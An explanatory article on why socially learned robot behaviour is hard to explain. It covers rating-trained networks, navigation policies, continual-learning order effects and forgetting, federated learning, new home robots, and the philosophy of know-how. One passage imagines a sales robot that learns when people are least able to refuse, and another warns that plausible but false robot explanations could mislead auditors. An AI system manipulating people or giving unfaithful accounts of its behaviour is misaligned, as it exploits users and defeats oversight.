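# Explaining social behaviour that robots have learned

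## How robots learn social behaviour and what it means to explain it

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people in ways that follow human social expectations. Some guide visitors through museums, some lead exercises in care homes, and some clean the floor while the family is at home. Engineers mostly wrote the social behaviour of early robots by hand. Now they often let the robot learn it from examples of what people do, from people's judgements of what the robot does, or from long practice in simulation, and some robots keep learning after delivery. Because nobody wrote the learned behaviour down, it is harder for people who live with the robot, or whose job is to assess it, to find out why it did what it did.

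Suppose a household robot is due to vacuum the living room while four guests sit there talking. Most people in its position would wait, though they might go ahead if the guests were at the far end of a large room or the host had asked for a clean floor before dinner. A social norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a community follow and expect one another to follow in a given context. "Don't vacuum over a conversation" is presumably one, although few people have heard it stated. They rely instead on a practised ability to respond well, which the biologist and philosopher Francisco Varela called ethical know-how.

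A robot that has learned to wait has a policy, a learned mapping from what it senses to what it does. In most of the work below, the policy is or contains a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs are right, but none of them necessarily represents the norm of waiting.

### Learning from ratings and corrections

The example of the vacuuming robot is close to a real experiment. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, generated 1,000 scenes of a simulated living room, with people, children and animals in different positions. They asked people on a crowdsourcing site how appropriate it would be for the robot to vacuum, mop, carry food, start a conversation and so on, and gathered 15 opinions per scene on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5. When the robot stood close to people, ratings for vacuuming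 and carrying large objects fell, while ratings for starting a conversation rose. They then trained a network to predict the ratings from 29 numbers that describe the scene, such as the distances to the three nearest people, whether the robot faces a group, and whether music is playing. On scenes held back from training, the network's typical error was about half a point.

A network like this only scores actions, so an engineer must add a step that picks the best-scoring action to turn it into a policy. The network still shows roughly what information an explanation can draw on. None of the 29 numbers records whether anyone is speaking, and the raters saw only still pictures. If a robot with this network waits during a conversation, it does so because people are near it or grouped together. The explanation "I waited because you were talking" would therefore be false, even if it sounded natural.

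Ratings also conceal disagreement. *Mind the Context* (2026), a study of continual learning (training on a sequence of new experiences while trying to keep what was learned before), averages everybody's ratings of a scene into a single target for each action. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, object to this practice, since one person may find a robot serving food helpful where another finds it unsafe around a child or a dog. They borrow a method from recommender systems, the software that suggests films and products, and predict the score that a particular person *u* would give to action *a* in scene *i*:

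$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = (p_u \odot \bar{q}_i + h_i)^\top r_a + b_u + b_i + b$$

Here $p_u$ is a list of numbers for the person, $r_a$ is a list for the action, and $h_i$ is a list that a network computes from the description of the scene; $\bar{q}_i$ is $h_i$ plus adjustments learned for that scene. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the *b* terms account for strict raters, popular scenes and the overall average. One of the two datasets had 444 raters with only about 21 annotations each, but the method still improved predictions across datasets and network designs. It stores what it learns about a person's preferences for robot behaviour in $p_u$. These numbers predict well, but they have no labels, so they would probably explain little to the person they describe.

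Unlike a rating, a correction comes during the interaction, when the user says "not now" or tells the robot to keep its voice down. Software can treat the correction as a reward or a penalty and adjust the policy slightly. Ozbey and colleagues cite earlier work that uses people's immediate reactions in this way to adjust a robot's style of speech. People can also give reasons, as the raters in the living-room experiment did when they had to explain their scores in free text. *GRACE* (2024) combines such explanations with a large language model to choose household actions. The explanations give the raters' own reasons, but a network trained on them may not act for the same reasons.

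### Learning to move among people

Most of the other methods are easiest to see in social navigation, which means moving acceptably among people. According to Baghel et al. (2020), in *A Toolkit to Generate Social Navigation Datasets*, a robot should stay out of people's personal space and out of the way of people walking. It should not pass between two people who are interacting, or between a person and the screen they are looking at, and it should adjust its speed to people's comfort. These rules are easy to state but hard to quantify. A robot that always keeps a generous distance from everyone, for example, may never get through a busy doorway. Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025), in *Social robot navigation*, tested existing systems in simulated corridors, doorways and intersections, and found that many of the learned ones did better than hand-built models in realistic situations. This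 is presumably why researchers accept learned policies that they find hard to interpret.

Learning from demonstrations is the most direct method. In behavioural cloning, the simplest version, engineers record someone doing the task and train a network to output the same action in the same situation. Alyassi and colleagues describe a dataset of 100 km of human walking, recorded with a helmet full of sensors, and a system that learned from 1.3 hours of a person driving a motorised wheelchair. Cloning copies the demonstrator's actions but not the reasons for them, and it works poorly in changing surroundings because the recordings are fixed.

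Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the same sort of recording. It looks for a reward function, a formula that scores how well things are going, under which the demonstrator's behaviour would make sense, and then trains a policy to score highly on that formula. The formula is only a guess at what the demonstrator cared about, but an engineer can at least look at it. (Not every demonstrator is human, incidentally. Some systems in the review cloned paths that an older collision-avoidance algorithm had computed, so whatever manners they have are second-hand from an equation.)

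In reinforcement learning the engineers write the reward function themselves and let the robot find its own way to a high score by trial and error, nearly always in simulation, where a collision hurts nobody. One well-known system, CADRL, learns a value function *V* that estimates how good a situation is likely to turn out. It then acts by the rule

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} V(T(s,a))$$

From the present situation *s*, CADRL considers each candidate velocity *a*, predicts the next situation *T(s,a)* assuming that everyone else keeps walking as they are, and chooses the velocity with the best value. Its successor, SA-CADRL, put social norms, such as those about overtaking, directly into the reward. A later version, GA3C-CADRL, removed the explicit norms to keep the reward simple. Someone asking why SA-CADRL overtakes as it does could therefore find at least part of the answer in a line of the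 training code. GA3C-CADRL has no such line, so any politeness in its overtaking has to come from the other terms of the reward and from the other agents it trained with.

When a robot learns in simulation, the people around it are simulated too, and how they behave affects what it learns. Some researchers train many copies of the robot together, which teaches each copy to expect everyone else to behave as it does. Others use artificial pedestrians, which in one case avoided each other but did not respond to the robot's path. A robot trained this way may hang back from people because the pedestrians never gave way to it, rather than because it learned to be courteous. Researchers have also included human preferences in the reward. One group showed people pairs of paths, asked which was better, and trained a second model on the answers, which they used as part of the reward. Another approach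 keeps safety, speed and comfort as separate objectives so that someone can change the balance between them after training.

The newest approach uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The most relevant ones here take in images as well as text. Their training gives them a good deal of information about human manners that no roboticist supplied. In the systems that Alyassi and colleagues review, such a model may choose a general direction and speed for a conventional planner to refine, or pick out groups of people for the planner to go around. Language models that can write code have also produced reward functions from a plain description of someone's preferences. At the end of 2025, the image-and-text models were still too slow to control a robot's moment-to-moment reactions in a crowd, so they mostly worked above or beside a faster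 controller. This makes it harder to explain why a robot swerved. The large model can readily produce an explanation, but the controller may have turned the wheels because of a laser reading that the large model never received.

### Explanation and its neighbours

Suppose the robot switches on its vacuum cleaner in the middle of the conversation. An explanation gives the cause of that action. Perhaps the robot's camera missed two of the guests, so the network scored the room as nearly empty. That error would explain the noise but not justify it. A justification gives a reason why the action was acceptable, whatever caused it. Perhaps the host had asked for a clean floor by seven, which may justify the action even if the request played no part in the network's calculation.

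Transparency is broader than either. A robot is transparent to a person who can get the information they need to understand, predict or check it, so it can be transparent to its engineers and opaque to the guests. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "interpretability" to mean that a person can follow how a model gets from input to output. Legibility is about the robot's visible behaviour. If the robot turns towards its charging dock and the guests can see that it is leaving, its movement is legible, and they can tell this without inspecting the network.

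Roboticists do not keep to these meanings. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 papers and found transparency, expressivity, understandability, predictability and communicability all in use for roughly what others called explainability. Some researchers used "transparency" for a quality of the interface, and others used it for revealing to a human teacher what the robot did not yet know. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues define explainability as an agent's ability to provide information about its inner workings "using social cues", so that an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. They also use "justification" for a robot's account of its own reasoning, which is an explanation in the terms above. Their definition fits a robot that glances at an object before picking it up, but it excludes the log file, which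 is not a social cue and may be what an investigator wants most.

The meaning of "legibility" has varied just as much. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of the terms, groups "legibility or transparency" together as a property of the robot's goal. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) distinguishes explainability, which concerns the reasons for behaviour, from legibility, which concerns whether a person can tell what the robot intends by watching it. It adds that work on explainability tends to be aimed at experts, while much of the work on legibility is aimed at non-experts. Researchers on automated planning use "interpretable" to describe behaviour, not models. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses it to cover legibility, predictability and explicability, which is roughly a match between the robot's behaviour and what the observer expects. *Measuring Transparency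 in Intelligent Robots* (2024) treats transparency as an overall score and varies explainability, legibility and predictability separately to see how each affects it.

The planners' versions have the merit of being exact. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), an observer has watched the first few steps of a robot's plan. The legibility of those steps is proportional to the probability that the observer now assigns to the truth about the robot, for instance to its real goal:

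$$\text{legibility} \propto P(\text{true goal} \mid \text{steps so far})$$

Predictability is proportional to the probability that the observer would complete the plan in the same way as the robot:

$$\text{predictability} \propto P(\text{observer's completion} = \text{robot's completion} \mid \text{steps so far})$$

A robot can score high on predictability and low on legibility, for example when its first moves are confusing but lead to a position from which only one continuation makes sense. Neither formula includes social norms, so a robot can be both legible and predictable and still be rude, as when it clearly signals that it is about to vacuum under guests' feet.

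### What a user and an auditor need

The differences in vocabulary matter more because people want different information. Wallkötter and colleagues cite an earlier taxonomy by Rosenfeld and Richardson that sorts the people who receive explanations into regular users, expert users and external entities. An auditor, meaning a regulator, certifier, investigator or independent evaluator who checks a robot on behalf of others, belongs with the external entities.

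The host with the noisy robot wants to know what it is about to do, how to stop it, whether it has noticed the grandmother on the sofa, and whether it will behave the same way tomorrow. The host may have only a few seconds to listen and no interest in neural networks. A rough answer is enough if it helps the host predict and correct the robot's behaviour. "It doesn't see people well when the curtains are closed" is a good explanation for the host, though an engineer would want more detail.

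An auditor usually did not see the behaviour in question, so they need records of which version of the policy was running, what the sensors registered, what feedback had changed the robot since it left the factory, and how it behaves in the many homes where nobody complained. The auditor also needs to know whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual causes of the behaviour, because a plausible but wrong explanation could put a faulty robot back into use. Households may not want to hand over some of the most useful evidence, such as recordings from inside the living room.

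Whether people think a robot behaved well can depend on their viewpoint. Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, had 24 people in virtual reality judge the same robot paths from overhead, from the position of the nearest pedestrian, whom the robot passed at 0.95 metres, and from that of a pedestrian about two and a half metres away. People found the robot significantly more disturbing (scary, creepy, uncanny or weird) from the nearest position than from either of the others. A nod of the robot's head made it seem more sociable from the pedestrians' positions but did not significantly reduce the disturbance. The sample was small and young, and nobody was at risk of a real collision. But designers normally use the overhead view to test and tune these policies in simulation, and anyone replaying a log is likely to use it too. An auditor who relied on that view could approve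 a robot that people near it have good reason to dislike.

### Robots that adapt to their owners in 2026

How soon ordinary households will face these questions depends on what companies deliver, and so far they have offered more announcements than evidence. The most ambitious claims about social learning concern the Familiar, a furry four-legged companion robot about the size of a small dog. Colin Angle, former head of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, unveiled the prototype in May 2026, and sales should begin in 2027. *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots* (Crowe, 2026) reports that a compact model on the device interprets facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice, and that a "behavior engine" trained on thousands of short stories then selects a response based on personality, memory and the situation. Angle says that each robot's personality will evolve as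 it interacts with its owner. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) repeats the company's further claims that the robot learns the household's routines and moods and how to respond to them. Both articles rely on what the makers say, and neither reports a trial in which a Familiar measurably changed its behaviour to suit someone.

The company 1X has opened pre-orders for its humanoid robot NEO at $20,000 for early access, with the first home deliveries planned for 2026. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* expected the first American homes to have one by the end of the year. 1X says in a press release that NEO is starting to learn on its own and can now generate actions across "countless scenarios". Independent reporters are more cautious. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, writes that NEO still needs help, and Vargas (2026),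 in *Home robots can already walk*, finds its hands impressive but reliable autonomy still missing. According to The Robot Report, when NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which is also meant to help it learn. If NEO then steps tactfully around a guest, the employee may have been steering it, so an explanation of the behaviour must first establish who was in control.

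Robots already at work in homes are simpler. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot, Stretch 4, that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing with a couple in Durham. Several times a day, it rolls into the living room, asks the husband, who has dementia, whether he wants to exercise ("Please answer yes or no"), and reminds him to eat lunch and drink water. According to the article, humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes and could injure a frail person by falling.

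If the Familiar learns as its makers say, its behaviour will be hard to explain to both owners and auditors. It has no screen and does not speak, so an owner who wonders why it has started to keep its distance will have only its movements to interpret, unless the company provides another source of explanation. An auditor who tests a new one will learn little about one that has spent a year with a particular family.

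## Why behaviour adapted step by step is hard to trace

When a robot keeps learning in a family's home, each correction changes it a little by altering numbers that earlier corrections set. Real policies have far too many of these numbers to follow by eye. A toy robot with only two has most of the same difficulties, and anyone can check its calculations with pencil and paper.

### Two lessons in two orders

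The toy robot scores vacuuming with the formula

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times (\text{people near}) + w_2 \times (\text{music on})$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 if it is not. Both weights start at zero, and the robot refrains from vacuuming whenever the score falls below −0.3. Feedback takes the form of a target score, and the software adjusts the weights by the rule

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.5\,(\text{target} - \text{score})\,x$$

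where $x$ lists the ones and zeros that describe the situation. Only the weights of features that are present can change.

In Lesson A, people are listening to music and someone scolds the robot for vacuuming, so the target is −1. In Lesson B, people are nearby but no music is playing, and nobody minds the vacuuming, so the target is 0.

If Lesson A comes first, the robot's score is 0 and the target is −1, so both weights drop to −0.5. In Lesson B, the robot then scores the quiet room at −0.5, but the target is 0, so the rule raises the weight on people to −0.25. If Lesson B comes first, the score already matches the target, so the weights don't change. Lesson A then lowers both to −0.5.

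| Order of lessons | Final weights (people, music) | Score beside people, no music | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (−0.25, −0.5) | −0.25 | vacuums |
| B, then A | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | refrains |

Both robots had the same two lessons, but the one that learned B first now refuses to vacuum in the same situation where its owners let it continue. If they ask why it never cleans while they are in the room, the true answer involves the order of two events they have probably forgotten.

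Behaviour adapted step by step is hard to trace partly because the feedback does not identify which feature was wrong. The person in Lesson A may have minded only because of the music, but the target applies to the whole situation, so the rule splits the correction equally between people and music. Lesson B can repair this only if it comes afterwards. In a real living room, "not now" might refer to the noise, the hour, the sleeping dog or the robot's position in front of the television, and the software has to spread the correction over all of them.

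The robot that learned Lesson A first has also begun to forget it. Right after Lesson A, it scored the musical evening at −1, as its owners wanted. After Lesson B, the score is −0.75, although nobody has said anything more about music.

An investigator also cannot work backwards from the weights. Suppose the family whose robot learned B first now repeats Lesson B. The weight on people halves to −0.25, and the two robots become identical. Nothing inside them shows that one was taught A then B, while the other was taught B, A, then B again.

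Repetition removes the order effect in this example. If the lessons keep alternating, both robots approach the weights (0, −1), which satisfy both lessons exactly. Most households will not repeat the lessons this way, though engineers can imitate the repetition by storing old lessons and replaying them. Even these weights produce behaviour that neither lesson taught. When music is playing in an empty room, the score is −1, so the robot does not vacuum even though there is nobody to disturb.

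### A norm spread over fifty thousand numbers

Each weight in the toy robot at least has a label. The network that Tjomsland and colleagues trained to rate household actions has 29 inputs, a hidden layer of 800 units, and 32 outputs (a score and an uncertainty estimate for each of 16 actions). In its ordinary form, the network has just under 50,000 adjustable numbers.

Every hidden unit receives all 29 inputs and contributes to all 16 actions. A correction about vacuuming therefore changes numbers that also affect the score for carrying drinks. No single number holds the norm against vacuuming close to people, so an engineer could not delete that norm without disturbing other behaviour. Attribution tools can estimate how much the distance to people mattered to a score, but they usually analyse the finished network, so they do not identify which lesson made distance matter.

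Fifty thousand is also small by current standards. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) adapted a robot foundation model with more than three billion parameters. Even the compact add-on they tried, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters, had about 120 million.

### What a robot loses when it learns something new

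Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting for the severe form of the fading in the toy example, in which training on new material overwrites what the network learned before. Tjomsland and colleagues measured it in 2020 on MANNERS-DB, their collection of rated living-room scenes. They trained the same kind of network in three ways. Its average error on the five-point scale was 0.480 when it learned all 16 actions at once, 0.530 when it learned the actions performed within a circle around the robot and then those performed along a path, and 0.630 when it learned the actions one at a time.

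The amount of training data differed too. The network had roughly 8,500 examples when it learned everything together and 4,400 for each of the two groups, but only about 500 for each single action. Some of the rise to 0.630 may therefore come from having less data rather than from forgetting.

All three figures come from a network in which each weight has a mean and a spread, the spread being a measure of how uncertain the weight still is. For the two sequential versions, the researchers used the spread $\sigma_i$ to set how fast each weight's mean could change:

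$$\eta_i = \sigma_i\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the general learning rate. Weights that earlier lessons have settled get a small spread, so they change slowly, while uncertain weights can still change freely.

In the version published in 2022, Tjomsland and colleagues added an ordinary network without this protection. Its error was 0.463 when it learned all the actions jointly, 0.600 when it learned them in two groups, and 0.968 when it learned the sixteen actions one at a time. The two-group result is the cleaner evidence, because each action had as many examples as in joint training. When their figures are averaged by group, the error rises from about 0.45 to 0.71 for the actions learned first, but only from 0.48 to 0.49 for those learned second.

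The protection helped some skills more than others. After the second group of lessons, the protected network was about as good at judging when to carry cold food within the circle as the network trained on everything together (0.403 against 0.420). For carrying small objects, such as plates and toys, its error was more than twice as large (0.879 against 0.386). A person reading the second group of lessons could not have guessed that this skill would suffer.

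*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) derives upper limits on the expected amount of forgetting, which depend on how much data each task has, how far apart the best weights for any two tasks are, and what order the tasks come in. These limits don't predict how much forgetting will occur. Calculating one also requires the best weights for each task, which nobody is likely to know for a family's scattered corrections.

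### Carrying manners from room to room

The network in MANNERS-DB never left the living room. *Mind the Context*, from August 2026, moves the problem through six simulated settings: a home, two large offices, a hallway, a meeting room and a small office. Cleaning around a group of people may be acceptable at home and disruptive in a meeting, so the robot must learn the new room's norms without losing the old ones. From an image of the scene, the network predicts the average human rating of nine actions. Ideally, training would find the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the total error $E$ over all the rooms:

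$$E(\theta) = E_1(\theta) + \dots + E_6(\theta), \qquad E_t(\theta) = \text{average of } \lVert f_\theta(x) - y \rVert^2 \text{ over the scenes in room } t$$

In this formula, $x$ is a scene, $y$ is its list of nine average ratings and $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's prediction. Averaging within each room stops a room with many scenes from outweighing the others. But once a robot has reached the hallway, it no longer has all its examples from the home, so it cannot compute the sum.

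The researchers approximate it with replay. The robot keeps a memory of 60 old examples, 5% of the training set, divided about equally among the rooms it has visited. In each new room it trains on a mixture of new and remembered scenes. By the sixth room, the memory holds about a dozen scenes from each earlier room, including about a dozen of the 600 from the home. Which scenes remain presumably affects what the robot retains, so an account of its behaviour would have to include the memory's contents as well as the lessons.

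The study also separates the room from the people. Software finds the people, animals and robots in the image and makes two versions of it. The first covers them with boxes and adds ten decoy boxes, so that the covered areas don't reveal where people stood. The second shows only the people, animals and robots, on a blank background. Two networks process the two images, and a final set of layers combines their results into scores.

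With both replay and separate processing of the room and the people, the average error was 0.78. It rose to 0.81 without replay and fell to 0.76 with training on all the rooms together. Replay also reduced forgetting, measured as the average rise in error on earlier rooms, from 0.08 to 0.02. The benefit of separating the room from the people is less certain. A single network that processed the whole image, with the same replay, had an error of 0.79, and the difference of 0.01 is smaller than the variation between test runs.

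Separation could still be useful for explanation, since an engineer could change the room and leave the people alone, then see which change moves the score. The final layers mix the two sources before they produce any score, though, so separate inputs do not guarantee separate reasons. *Mind the Context* leaves the analysis of what each half has learned to future work. (Finding the people also took about seven seconds per image on the researchers' computer, which is a long time to stand in a doorway deciding whether to come in.)

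### How much the order matters outside the toy example

There is a proof that order matters for more than two weights. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, studied a simple linear network that learns a series of tasks, finishing each before it starts the next. When the inputs have many more dimensions than the hidden factors that generate them, the expected total error at the end is

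$$\bar{\epsilon} = \lVert R^{1/2} M \rVert_F^2, \qquad \text{where } M = I - (I + U)^{-1} S$$

$S$ is a table of how similar the inputs of each pair of tasks are, $R$ is the corresponding table for the correct outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The double bars with an $F$ mean squaring every entry of the result and adding up the squares. The error depends on the order of the tasks through $U$, which keeps only the entries of $S$ above the diagonal. These entries cover every pair of tasks in any order, but with three or more tasks, reordering them moves the similarities to different positions, which generally changes the error.

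Li and Hiratani conclude from this that the least typical tasks should be taught first and the most typical last, and that dissimilar tasks should be next to each other. Both rules also improved results for more complex networks on standard image collections. The gains from a better order can be small. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which a model that learned the same tasks in two orders ended with average accuracies of 94% and 91.6%.

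The order of learning has so far had a modest effect on social behaviour. *Mind the Context* compares five orders of its six rooms, and the overall error stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. The error for the home varied more, from 0.84 when the robot learned it last to 0.93 in the two orders that alternated contrasting rooms. It was 0.88 in the default order, where the home came first. The two alternating orders roughly follow Li and Hiratani's second rule, but their overall error was no lower. *Mind the Context* treats the result for the home as a possible pattern because the differences are small.

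*What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment on traffic, suggests why order sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. The study trained systems to predict where road users would go in four road layouts. It tested all 24 possible orders with four learning methods, three times each, for 288 runs. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in two measures, the error on each layout just after learning it and the later change in that error. At least 90% of this effect was due to which layout came first, because the layout with the least data was a poor starting point for an untrained network. After the first stage, order mattered about as much as chance differences between training runs. Order may have made so little difference in *Mind the Context* because its networks had already trained on a large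 collection of photographs and did not have to learn to process images from scratch in the first room.

If so, a household robot with a well-trained base may be less sensitive to the order of its lessons than the toy robot. But the evidence consists of average errors, and two robots with almost the same average error could disagree about many particular evenings, especially those near the threshold for acting. In *Mind the Context*, one image-and-text model with no training on the ratings had an error of 0.86, close to the best system's 0.78, even though its scores had a slight tendency to fall where people's rose.

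Chance also makes it hard to reconstruct a robot's history by repeating its training. Li and colleagues compared four learning methods and found that their ranking was exactly reversed between two training orders that differed only in the last two layouts. They traced the reversal to random variation in training on the first layout, which both orders shared. An investigator could therefore train a new robot on the same lessons in the same order and still get different behaviour.

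### Feedback from people who disagree

So far each lesson has had one correct answer, but residents can disagree. If one resident gives vacuuming beside people a target of −1 and another gives it 0, the average is −0.5. A toy robot trained to that average does not vacuum beside people, and the resident who never minded cannot tell that this behaviour is a compromise.

Compromises of this kind are common in the data. Tjomsland and colleagues calculated how well any two raters agreed, on a measure that equals 1 for complete agreement and is close to 0 when one person's ratings barely help predict another's. The figure was 0.317 for vacuuming within the circle and 0.043 for carrying cold food. Averages over all 15 raters were much more reliable, at 0.848 and 0.355. Averaging therefore gave the network a fairly steady target for vacuuming, even though individual raters agreed only loosely. The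 researchers suggest that carrying food is less intrusive, so its appropriateness is more ambiguous. *Mind the Context* averages only about three ratings per image, so one strict rater can shift the result considerably.

The network in MANNERS-DB produces an uncertainty estimate, which should rise where raters disagree, but the estimate does not show who disagreed or why. The network also did not learn from the raters' written reasons. One rater wrote of a scene without people that "Noise is not a problem, since the room is empty", but a network trained only on scores could match this person's rating without any information about noise.

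The recommender method of Ozbey and colleagues learns a separate list of numbers for each person, so it does not have to treat everyone as the average person. For their best model, this reduced the error on individual ratings from 1.26 to 1.09 and raised the correlation with those ratings from 0.31 to 0.57. It also makes the source of a change harder to find. The method learns each person's list together with lists for the actions, which depend on everyone's ratings. If the company retrains the system with ratings from new customers, the predictions for an old customer can therefore change even though that person has given no new ratings. When someone has given only a few ratings, the prediction depends more on a part of the formula that is the same for everybody. The personal part gains influence gradually as the person gives more ratings, so no single event marks when the robot starts to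 follow its owner's preferences.

A personal list also assumes there is a stable preference to record. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people written descriptions of situations at home and asked what a companion robot should do. The collection has 210 situations and 18 possible behaviours, and each person judged about 40 situations. On average, the most popular behaviour in a situation got 51.5% of the choices. Many people also accepted behaviours they would not have chosen. In one situation where the robot was low on battery, 12 of 17 people thought quietly keeping someone company was appropriate, but only one preferred it. Most wanted the robot to go and charge.

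Each questionnaire also repeated one situation. The second time, 56 people chose a different behaviour and 43 chose the same one. With one repeated question per person, Xu and colleagues could not tell changing preferences from inattention. Either way, a robot that learned from the first answer would often have seemed wrong by the end of the questionnaire. Language models would not reproduce the variety in people's choices. In the same situations, seven models, each answering under 16 assigned personalities, produced between 2.1 and 3.5 different choices on average, while an equal number of people produced 4.7.

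### When every household has a different robot

Federated learning could let robots in different homes learn from one another without any family handing over recordings. Each robot trains on its own data and sends only the changes in its network to a server. The server averages the changes from all the robots and sends the result back.

In *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning*, Churamani, Checker and colleagues (2024) applied this to the living-room scenes of MANNERS-DB. They split each robot's network in two. The lower layers, which extract features from the image, go into the shared average. The upper layers, which turn those features into ratings of actions, stay in the home because they may reveal what the family finds acceptable.

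To limit forgetting, each robot also trains a generator, a small network that produces artificial features resembling those of earlier scenes. The upper layers rate these features, and the robot trains on them alongside its new lessons, so it doesn't need to store old images. But part of its training then consists of its own earlier judgements about scenes that never took place, and an error in those judgements can persist after no record of the original lesson remains.

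Churamani and colleagues simulated groups of two and ten robots that first learned the actions within a circle and then those along a path. They describe their method as the best across all evaluations. After both tasks, its ratings correlated best with people's in every comparison, and its error was lowest with ten robots (0.553 without extra training images). With two robots, however, its error was 0.677, higher than the 0.533 of a simpler method that stored and replayed old examples. The method also transferred badly to new rooms. When *Mind the Context* adapted it to the six settings, its error was 2.09. A robot that rated every action 3 out of 5 would have done better, because it could never be wrong by more than 2, though the original developers might have adapted the method better.

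Averaging also works less well on real robots. Duan and colleagues trained robot arms at separate sites to stack coloured cubes. With two sites, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded in 70.8% of trials, compared with 55.0% for the federated model. With three sites, the figures were 67.8% and 43.3%. The arms were all the same type, but their calibration differed so much that the typical wrist positions at two of the sites were about 100 degrees apart. Stacking cubes is not a social skill, and homes will presumably differ in more ways than how their robots are calibrated.

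In simulation, Duan and colleagues also let each site keep part of the model private, as Churamani and colleagues had done with the upper layers. The sites' complete models succeeded in 71% to 97% of trials on their own tasks, depending on the model and which part they shared. The server's copy, which contained only the shared part, scored 0% in every configuration they tested. An auditor who asked the company for "the model" would get something that could not do the task. The complete policies exist only in the homes, and each one is different.

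For care settings, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends explicit "adaptation budgets" (presumably limits on how far a robot may change), simple diagnostics that show how the robot's behaviour has adapted, and a safe way to roll changes back. The toy robot shows why rolling back is difficult. Suppose the family whose robot learned A and then B decides that Lesson A was a mistake. Lesson A lowered both weights by 0.5, so an engineer might add 0.5 to each. The result is (0.25, 0), a slight preference for vacuuming beside people, which neither lesson taught. Lesson B raised the weight on people only to correct the effect of Lesson A, so once Lesson A is removed, that increase is no longer needed. To undo Lesson A properly, the engineer needs a saved version from before it and a record of everything that came after.

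## The view that social skill is know-how and cannot be reduced to rules

An engineer who searches a robot's trained network for the norm against vacuuming while people are talking will not find it in any one place. Some philosophers would expect this, because they think people don't store most of their social norms as rules either. A good host notices that a guest wants to leave, or that a joke has gone far enough, and acts without consulting a rule. If manners are a skill of this kind, there may never have been a rule behind the robot's behaviour, and transparency has to mean something other than stating one.

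### Knowing how and knowing that

In the 1940s, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle popularised the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Knowing that is knowledge of facts, such as that guests dislike noise, while knowing how is the ability to do something well, such as keeping guests comfortable. Ryle's main argument against reducing know-how to knowledge of facts and rules is that doing so leads to a regress. If acting intelligently always meant first consulting a rule and then applying it, people would also have to choose and apply that rule intelligently. For that they would need a further rule about choosing rules, then another about choosing that one, and so on, and they would never act. So people must sometimes be able to act intelligently without consulting a rule.

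The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot state, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall. For a steady turn at speed $v$ with the bicycle leaning at an angle $\theta$, physics gives the sharpness of the curve as

$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g \tan\theta}{v^2}$$

where $r$ is the radius of the turn and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, the same lean requires a curve four times as sharp. Cyclists conform to this formula without knowing it, and someone who has only memorised it will still fall off.

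A rule can describe a skill exactly even when the skilled person does not use it. But a robot's learned policy is itself a formula, with perhaps fifty thousand numbers in it, and a computer follows it exactly. In that sense, every skill a computer has reduces to rules. Defenders of know-how can still deny that a skill must depend on a rule short enough for a person to state and use.

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher known for his criticism of artificial intelligence, described how people move from following rules to acting skilfully. Gallagher (2024) summarises his account in *An Adventure in Ethics*, a lecture on Dreyfus and Varela. Novices depend on instructions, as when a learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named. With practice they rely less on rules and more on intuition, until as experts they simply see what the situation requires. Dreyfus thought that reflection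 interrupts expert performance, which he sometimes called mindless. He extended the account to ethics, describing a virtuous person as an expert who sees the right thing to do and does it.

Varela took over much of this in *Ethical Know-How* (1999), including a passage from John Dewey about the many useful things people do without thinking, such as dressing and getting on and off streetcars. Gallagher remarks that Varela had learned his Dewey through Dreyfus, who had used the same quotation years earlier. Varela's best argument is that people respond to one another's needs all day long but only occasionally stop to deliberate about right and wrong, so a theory of ethics that begins with deliberation begins with the exceptions. Nearly all the manners a household robot needs, such as stepping aside, lowering its voice or waiting, are everyday responses of this kind.

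### What Dreyfus left out

Gallagher thinks that Dreyfus's ethical expert could be merely clever. Aristotle distinguished cleverness at getting things done, which a criminal can have, from phronesis, or practical wisdom, which also requires knowing what is good. Gallagher recalls a panel in Oslo at which Dreyfus did not seem to recognise this distinction. It matters for robots that learn by trial and error, because a sales robot that had learned exactly when people find it hardest to refuse would be socially skilled by Dreyfus's account.

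Varela takes the missing idea of the good from Buddhism, in which the good is compassion, which aims to reduce other people's suffering as well as one's own. This idea does not follow from his theory of skilled action. The philosopher Dan Hutto has objected to several similar theories that people cannot learn how they ought to act from a description of how living things do act. Gallagher replies that Varela looked for his ethics elsewhere and claimed only that it was compatible with his account of the mind. An engineer who accepts Varela's account of skill therefore still has to decide what the robot should be skilled at.

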